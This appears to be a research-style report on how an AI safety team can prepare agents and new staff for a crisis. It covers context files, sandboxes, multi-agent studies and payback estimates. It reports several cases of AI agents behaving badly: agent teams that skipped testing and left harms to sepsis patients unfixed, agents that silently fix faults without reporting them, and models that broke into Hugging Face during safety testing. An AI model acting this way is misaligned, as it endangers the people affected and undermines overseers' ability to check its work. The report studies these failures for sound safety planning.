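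One fact in a context file does seem to have helped, namely that a project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 1.7 to 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and took about 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri noticed this only when looking for explanations afterwards. The finding rests on five tasks, one of which went against the trend, and Codex saved no time. Still, the warning could plausibly save time by discouraging full test runs, and a borrowed engineer would want it too.

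### Why the studies disagree

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a clearer benefit. Codex recreated 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the developers' context file. The file cut the median time from 99 seconds to 70 (29%) and the median amount of text the agent generated by 17%.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured speed and did not test whether the changes were correct, and an agent could reach the same right or wrong answer sooner with a context file. The results on cost are harder to reconcile. With a context file, Codex generated less text in their experiment, but it reasoned more and cost more in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, chose context files that described the project's structure and conventions,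 and ran a version of GPT-5.2 made for coding. Any of these choices might explain the difference. Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude, which weakens Khatri's suggestion that the earlier studies disagreed because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude.

For a team in a crisis, the disagreement hardly matters. Half a minute saved or 16 cents spent is trivial next to the half hour that a researcher might need to review the result. A more important use of the file is to prevent mistakes that would waste that half hour. For the dangerous-advice evaluation, it might contain only this:

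```
- The full test suite takes 40 minutes. Run tests/scoring first.
- Use the trusted run's saved settings. Never change the grader.
- Scores from before 3 March used a faulty grader. Ignore them.
- If the trusted score does not reproduce within 2 points, stop and report it.
```

No agent could work out the third line from the code. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend including only instructions that agents need and can't find in the project's other documents. A team can start with an empty file and add a line whenever an agent makes a mistake that a single fact would have prevented.

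### Task descriptions, tests and sandboxes

Better task descriptions made a much larger difference. As a check on their method, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the task descriptions for well-known projects to include how to reproduce the problem, what should happen instead and, for new features, exactly what the code must do. Without any context file, the new descriptions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57% to 71% and Qwen's from 30% to 47%.

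These gains are probably larger than a team could expect, because the model that rewrote the descriptions had been given the correct solutions and told not to reveal them. A team has no solution to provide for an unsolved problem, but a researcher often knows what a satisfactory answer would look like and can describe it in the queue entry. An hour spent on the acceptance test is therefore likely to help agents more than an hour spent on an overview of the code, and it helps borrowed engineers too.

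Agents also need tests they can run themselves, to catch some of their mistakes before a person has to. Agents can do much of the setup. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked an agent to install each project and run its existing tests, at least one test passed in 87% of cases. In safety research, the equivalent of a test is often a trusted score to reproduce. If that takes a day, the team should also provide a 20-question version that runs in minutes, because an agent may otherwise keep rerunning the slow one, as Claude Code did with the 20-minute suite.

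A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. Khatri's sandbox blocked access to GitHub, contained no passwords and refused commands that would publish changes. It also removed each project's later history so that agents couldn't look up the answer. The starter permissions designed for borrowed engineers would suit agents too, but a single spending limit should cover all the agents together, since fifty of them can repeat the same expensive mistake within minutes.

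### When agents choose the experiments

All these tasks had a known right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions that did not. These were the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing time to produce a paper. The unpublished paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

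The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Yet the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and a paper over the page limit.

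The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents lacked the judgement to tell whether an idea was bad or had just been tested badly. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have sent the first agent back to its other two methods in a few minutes. Agents therefore need mentors' time too, and sooner than people do, because they can pursue a poor choice so quickly.

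Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared, although that agent used up its model budget in just over two days. Developers have released stronger models since. The contrast with Axiom's agents is still informative because they had a fixed theorem to prove and a program that checked every step.

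### When many agents share a job

Dividing a job among agents can create problems that a single agent would have avoided. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the results show which goal the agents gave up.

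In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models, but only 1 and 5 points for the weakest two.

Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on the synthetic patient records they had. Even when they saw the program miss patients, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their part. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

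Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. The table shows estimates across all five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points, which could be chance |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| Named safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points |
| One agent working alone | 24 points |

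The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Having a lead worked well with three models but unevenly with the other two. The specification alone helped inconsistently, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Only the lead and specification together worked with every model.

The same combination was also the most reliable in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, though it closed only part of the gap for one model. The gaps in this task were smaller, from 3 to 17 points. Mythos Preview had the smallest, but it was still 3 points, so a team can't assume that a better model will eliminate the problem. Unclaimed responsibility explained the recommender results less well. All the models came from Anthropic.

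These experiments measured a choice between safety and money, not errors in research, so applying them to a safety team takes some extrapolation. But a safety team could face a similar risk, because a queue entry that limits what a worker may change protects everyone else's work but also gives that worker a reason to ignore faults elsewhere. If six agents each modify part of an evaluation, the team should make one agent responsible for running the whole evaluation and investigating anything odd, then have a person check its report.

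### Is it still worth training people?

Agents might make human onboarding a poor investment. In the example, the team gains about 7 weeks of work from ten unprepared engineers and 40 from well-prepared ones. Agents need no mentoring in the usual sense. In the main experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, the best agents solved about 70% of the well-specified tasks, at little more than a dollar per attempt. Better models will probably be available by the time a crisis comes. *Automating AI Safety*, a post about preparing safety research for agents, suggests postponing projects that mostly need engineering. For example, a researcher might spend six months on ten small projects and then complete a large one in two months with better AI, instead of spending seven months on the large one now.

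The opposing argument is that agents make good human judgement more valuable. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this view with one in which human and AI effort simply add together, so a few more people hardly matter beside a large number of agents. If the two multiply instead, a team that understands its problem twice as well gets twice as much from every agent. The post says that under the multiplicative model, research experience gained today is worth ten times as much during crunch time, though it offers this figure as a simplification, not a measurement.

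The multiplicative model fits research like the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where better direction might have kept days of competent engineering from being wasted. For routine work, the two kinds of effort are closer to additive until someone has to check the results. Suppose agents finish 40 results a day, each takes half an hour to check, and the researchers can spare 12 hours a day between them. They can check 24 results, so the backlog grows by 16 a day, and starting more agents makes it grow faster. Adding two engineers who can each check results for six hours a day would clear it.

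So there is little reason to train ten people to carry out specified work, but a stronger reason than before to train two or three to judge it. This would change if agents could do the checking. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the original authors, but mixed the fatal ones in with minor complaints. Because both papers were poor, nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

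Even a team that prefers agents can't count on using them well from the first day. *Automating AI Safety* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagines, "quite optimistically", a year with "3x AIs" followed by a year with "10x AIs". Those two years would yield 13 years' worth of work, a gain of 11 years, but he expects that half the benefit might be lost to delays in integrating the AIs, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work. That would leave about six extra years, which is the figure he gives.

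*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a 3x AI as one that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast, once the company has had a reasonable time, such as six months, to integrate it. Greenblatt's figures are guesses about whole companies. But if a safety team needed even a third of that time to arrange permissions, write tests and learn which results to distrust, an eight-week crisis would be over before its agents were working properly.

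The team can get through much of this delay before a crisis by using agents in its ordinary work, as Hobbhahn urges in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. Africa reports second-hand that Anthropic does something similar, using shared documents and tools that let AI do as much of each person's job as possible, and that staff make videos of Claude at work to help people check it. Unlike preparation for a reserve of borrowed engineers, preparation for agents can start to help the team in the same week, and the team can learn from the agents' failures which permissions, tests and instructions still need work.

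## What could an AI safety team build now at modest cost?

Work on permissions, playbooks or instructions for agents takes the eight researchers away from research. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much more valuable an hour of their time will be in a crisis than it is now.

### Spending months to save days

Some AI safety researchers believe it will be worth far more. They reason that the AI they worry about most, a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its developer is careless, doesn't exist yet, so today's experiments have to use weaker models as stand-ins. They expect about 90% of the work that matters to fall between when a company finishes training the first such model and when it starts using the model internally. Few safety researchers would have access during that time, and the company might lose a billion dollars in revenue and some of its lead over competitors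 with each day of delay. If so, it makes sense to spend months now to save days, or even hours, later.

Some of the savings would come from research findings, such as a rough idea of which of two techniques to try first. Others would come from reusable tools, such as Inspect and TransformerLens, and from knowing who is good at which kind of work.

Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on how many researchers it saves time for and how much more an hour of their work is worth in the crisis than today. Suppose one researcher spends three months, or 520 hours, on preparation. If that saves all eight researchers two days each, it saves 128 hours, and preparation is worthwhile if an hour in the crisis is worth a little over four hours today. If it saves only one researcher two days, an hour in the crisis has to be worth more than 32 hours today. Both figures assume that the crisis is certain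 to come. Other researchers put the relative value of a crisis hour much lower and think that particularly good research today is worth about as much per hour as research in the crisis.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more general version of this argument in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He observed that people see distant threats poorly, so early research may address the wrong problem, and he guessed that specific research done then might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But he thought it better to build lasting capacity early if it needs little upkeep, because people can use it for longer and for whatever turns out to matter. A working setup for experiments is closer to that kind of capacity than a result about one method on one model. Ord was thinking in decades, though. If the crisis is a year or two away, researchers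 can see the threat more clearly and have less time to get enough use from a new tool to justify building it.

### Which objections apply to tools and documents?

Weak experiments can mislead a team as well as waste its time. If a technique works on a harmless stand-in but fails on the dangerous model, a team that trusted the early result enters the crisis confident in a false belief, which may be worse than having no belief. Defenders of early experiments reply that experienced researchers draw only rough conclusions from them, but admit that junior people tend to take the numbers too seriously.

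This is an objection to relying on research findings. The team can test a setup guide today by having an outsider follow it, without generalising from a stand-in. The problem affects documents only where they repeat findings, but a borrowed engineer may well take a sentence such as "technique A beats technique B" at face value. The team should therefore put the date and the model next to any result it quotes in an overview.

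A crisis may also have no clear start. A company might keep adding and swapping parts in a system of several models and tools, and notice only afterwards that the system as a whole had become dangerous. Testers may already be short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get far less time with models before release. The week before, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during safety testing.

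Researchers who put off important experiments until a crisis may never find a clear point at which to start. A reserve of engineers has the same problem, since someone has to decide when to call them in. The team could agree on a trigger in advance, such as two consecutive weeks in which urgent requests require more hours than the staff have. A working setup doesn't need a trigger, because every new hire uses it.

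AI labour could also make the tools obsolete. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* gives several reasons why companies might rebuild basic systems, such as the software that schedules jobs on a cluster, once AI does most of the work. Researchers now accept some inefficiency to save their own time, for example by rebuilding containers repeatedly to avoid trouble with Python. AI agents might instead share one machine and coordinate among themselves. Companies might also rewrite systems to suit new hardware, make code faster or improve security. But agents might submit jobs to the existing cluster, as researchers do, and the post leaves open how much companies will change.

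A rebuild would break launch scripts, access groups and pages that describe the cluster. It would not affect research findings, the glossary, dated records of decisions or the list of vetted helpers, so a team that expects a rebuild should work on those first.

### A payback test

The team can combine these considerations in one inequality. A project is worth building if

> ordinary savings + p × w × N × h > building hours + upkeep hours

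where

- p is the chance that the team uses the result in a crisis before it becomes obsolete;
- w is the worth of an hour in the crisis, measured in hours today;
- N is the number of newcomers in the crisis;
- h is the number of hours saved on each of them.

The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, uses a similar formula for warehouses, early warning systems and other preparations. For its *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study* (2026), WFP multiplied the saving in a severe disaster by the yearly rate of such disasters, reduced the result as the asset lost effectiveness, and divided it by the cost of building and running the asset. On average, each dollar spent saved $3.40 in emergency costs, and every activity for which WFP could calculate savings saved more than it cost. These results are probably too favorable, because the agency assessed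 its own work, chose activities partly because it had data on them, and relied on experts to judge what would have happened otherwise.

The result of such a calculation can easily depend on one assumption. WFP estimates that Rapid Start, a 16-hour online course for newcomers and emergency staff, saves ten dollars for every dollar spent, but it did not analyse any actual emergency. It assumed that the training cuts the cost of a response by 17%, a figure taken from general workforce research in which 1% more training went with 0.17% better performance. The 17% would therefore apply only if 16 hours doubled a person's training. A safety team should be equally suspicious of its own guess for h.

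In an invented example, the team of eight spends 120 hours on an overview, a playbook and some recordings, then four hours a month updating them for 18 months, for a total of 192 hours. It puts the chance of a crisis in that period, p, at 0.3, which is roughly equivalent to a 20% yearly chance. In a crisis, ten engineers would arrive, and the material would save 20 hours on each, half of the mentor week in the ramp-up model. The expected saving is therefore 0.3 × 10 × 20, or 60 crisis hours. If the material has no other use, w must exceed 3.2 for the work to be worthwhile.

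The result depends heavily on ordinary use. If nine routine hires each save the team 20 hours during those 18 months, the team recovers 180 of the 192 hours, and w only has to exceed 0.2. With a tenth hire, the team would recover the rest even without a crisis. Nine hires is a lot for a team of eight, although interns and transfers also count. With three hires, w must exceed 2.2.

The table shows how the required value of w changes with the chance of use and the hours saved on each newcomer.

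| Chance of use (p) | 10 hours saved each, no hires | 10 hours saved each, nine hires | 20 hours saved each, no hires | 20 hours saved each, nine hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The 10-hour columns may be more realistic, because mentoring a new hire at Beko normally took no more than 20 hours in total. But some experts could save more time. One whom Kara and colleagues interviewed spent about a day a week in onboarding meetings, and a team in that position could recoup its investment from ordinary hires alone.

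The right value of w depends on the kind of work the hour is spent on. Because agents can do much routine coding, an hour an engineer spends on it may be worth little more in a crisis than today, but an hour a researcher spends judging results could be worth many times more. The team should therefore favour projects that save its researchers' time over those that save only the newcomers' time.

Since w is a ratio, it also depends on what the researchers would otherwise do today. Testers who are already short of time have to put off valuable work to write a playbook. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommends spending the time before crunch time on problems that researchers must solve to use AI safely, and on those where AI will be slow to help. Taking a researcher off such a problem is a bigger loss than taking one off an experiment that agents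 could run next year.

The savings from several projects overlap, so the team can't just add them up. If engineers have already learned the layout of the code from a recorded walkthrough, a written overview saves them less. The team should apply the test to one project at a time, counting only the savings that project would add to those from projects already built.

### How quickly the material goes out of date

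The value of p depends on how long the material stays useful. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) tracked 32.5 million lines in 120 projects written in TypeScript, a language common in web applications. Developers had moved, rewritten or deleted half of the original lines within 1.3 years. If a rewritten line counts as the same line, half had disappeared after 3.0 years. The shorter figure is the better guide for a code tour, because a tour points to particular lines. The longer figure is better for a page that explains what a part of the program does. Research code probably changes faster than the code in this study.

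Lines of code also tend to disappear together. Of the lines whose first change was a deletion, about three-quarters were removed with their whole file or in a large edit, and Gurov's models could barely predict which lines those would be. A document may therefore stay accurate for a year and then become useless the day the team drops the module it describes. A good time to check the pages that mention a file is when the team removes it.

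People often forget to update documentation when the code changes. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, searched the documentation of 1,000 popular projects for names that were no longer in the code. They found at least one in 28.9% of the projects, and 82.3% had contained one at some point, typically for years before anyone fixed it. These figures don't include other kinds of documentation errors. The researchers have released their detector, so a team can run it instead of relying on someone to notice outdated names.

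Documents go out of date when the code they describe changes, and there is little sign that agents' code is changed sooner than people's. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, compared the two in 88 ways across 215 projects. Code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, they found no reliable difference once they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. These comparisons are between individual lines, so a team whose agents write three times as much code will still have more changes to document.

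### Comparing the projects

The hours in this table are estimates for a team of eight and cover building and one year of upkeep. They use the times that earlier sections gave for parts of the work, such as an hour per queue entry or half an hour per tour. The rest are guesses that a team should replace with its own.

| Project | Small version (estimated hours) | Full version (estimated hours) | Everyday use | How fast it goes out of date | Evidence that it helps |
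|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup test by an outsider | 16 | 50 | Every hire, and anyone with a new computer | Quickly, as libraries change | Fair: much research code fails for strangers, but nobody has measured what such a test saves |
| Access by role | 12 | 40 | Every hire, visitor and agent | Slowly, unless the cluster changes | Fair: developers often blame delays on access, but nobody has timed the remedy |
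| System overview | 9 | 40 | Hires, and agents with little else to read | In one to three years, often suddenly | Mixed: documents helped in some experiments, but a large study at Google found no effect |
| Recorded walkthroughs | 3 | 20 | Hires, and staff covering for a colleague | In about a year | Weak: one study with five learners |
| Playbook | 10 | 40 | Every hire | Slowly, apart from names and links | Weak: short courses teach basic skills, but few studies followed people into their work |
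| Task queue | 10 | 50 | Hires, interns and agents | Quickly, perhaps a tenth of it each month | Weak for people, better for agents |
| Assistant with cited sources | 10 | 80 | Everyone | Slowly, if it reads current code and records | Mixed: companies report faster starts, but people learned less in some experiments |

None of the projects has strong evidence behind it, so everyday usefulness should count for more when choosing between them. Access and the setup test cost more than the other small versions, but every hire benefits from them, and the evidence for them is slightly better. The task queue is the weakest choice if a crisis is the only reason to build it, because most of its entries may be stale by the time one comes. It looks better for a team that already gives agents well-defined tasks every week, since the agents would do the queued tasks before they go stale.

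The small version of the assistant is a commercial product with standing instructions to cite its sources. Most of the 80 hours for the full version would go into recording past decisions and writing test questions with known answers. The team would keep these records and questions if it later switched to a better product.

### A plan for 40 hours

A team with 40 hours could do four small projects, in this order:

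1. **Access by role (12 hours).** The team sets up the starter group, gets it approved and tries one account. The researcher who looks after the cluster maintains it, with the manager as deputy.
2. **Setup test by an outsider (16 hours).** The team saves the settings of one trusted run, watches a colleague from elsewhere repeat it and fixes the longest stops. The most recent hire maintains the setup guide.
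3. **System overview (9 hours).** One researcher writes two pages on the main parts of the code, about 20 terms that the team uses in its own way, and who knows what. That researcher maintains them.
4. **Recorded walkthroughs (3 hours).** Researchers record explanations that they are giving to a colleague anyway. Whoever gives the explanation replaces or deletes the recording when it becomes misleading.

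Access comes first because other departments have to approve it, and the team can't speed them up in a crisis. *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes the same problem in government hiring. WFP's experience with lists of vetted staff also supports arranging access early. In Malawi, a list of short-term workers cut recruitment time by 26 days per emergency. WFP's main report gives a saving of 43 days for a list of nutrition specialists, but the annex gives 99 for what appears to be the same list, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

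The team should run the setup test before writing the overview, because the outsider's questions show what the overview needs to explain. After that, an agent can repeat the test every month. *LLMoxie* (2026) describes an agent that follows setup instructions step by step in a container. The team should tell the agent to report every departure from the instructions, because a capable agent may silently fix a fault that would stop a person for an hour. The team should still arrange one drill a year with a human outsider.

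Recordings come last because there is so little evidence for them, but trying them takes only three hours. A senior developer at Beko suggested that existing tours could help people act quickly on unfamiliar code in a crisis when no expert is free, but nobody has tested this.

The whole plan should fairly easily save more time than it takes. Suppose the team adds three people in an ordinary year and faces a 20% chance of a crisis that brings ten engineers, for an average of five newcomers a year. Even if a crisis hour is worth no more than an ordinary one, the 40 hours are worthwhile if they save more than 8 hours per newcomer, which is half of what a newcomer loses by waiting two days for an account.

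### A plan for 400 hours

With the same assumptions, a 400-hour plan would have to save 80 hours per newcomer in its first year, twice the mentor time in the ramp-up model. Halving the ramp-up time would save that much if the newcomers' own time counts, but no study has shown that a plan like this can do it. If a crisis hour is worth ten ordinary hours, the plan has to save only about 17 hours per newcomer. The plan also takes less time in later years, when the team only has to maintain it.

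Sharing the work among teams is a safer way to justify it. Suppose three such teams at one company use the same material, together hire nine people a year and would receive 30 engineers in a crisis. Saving about 27 hours per newcomer would then be enough to justify the work, even if a crisis hour is worth no more than an ordinary one. WFP's highest return, $19 for every dollar, came from registration software that it built once for about $850,000 and used in eight countries, compared with $1.30 for food stored locally for an emergency.

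| Order | Project | Estimated hours | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The four projects in the 40-hour plan | 40 | As above |
| 2 | Run registry, including which results the team still trusts | 80 | Whoever runs an experiment adds it, and the researcher who looks after the cluster checks for gaps each month |
| 3 | Full versions of the first four projects | 110 | As above |
| 4 | Playbook, with a planted fault and one full rehearsal | 40 | The manager, with corrections from each new hire |
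| 5 | Assistant with cited sources | 80 | The researcher who looks after the cluster runs it, and a second researcher maintains the test questions |
| 6 | Task queue with 20 entries | 50 | The research lead, with a deputy who can also review results |

The registry comes before the assistant because the assistant needs it to answer questions about which results to trust. The queue comes last because its entries go out of date fastest, and a team can leave most of them unwritten if it sees no sign of a crisis. If agents already take tasks from a shared list, the queue should move up to third, since it would save time every week.

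Maintaining all this takes perhaps 100 of the 400 hours in the first year, or about two hours a week, so the manager has to take other work off the maintainers. The researcher who looks after the cluster maintains access, checks the registry and runs the assistant. That researcher will be one of the busiest people in a crisis, so a colleague should learn these tasks first.

The team doesn't have to commit all 400 hours at the start. After each stage, it can record how long the next hire or borrowed outsider takes to reproduce the trusted run and how much help they need. One person's time is a noisy measure, but the places where they get stuck show what to build next. If the next project wouldn't fix any of those problems, the researchers can keep the remaining hours for research.
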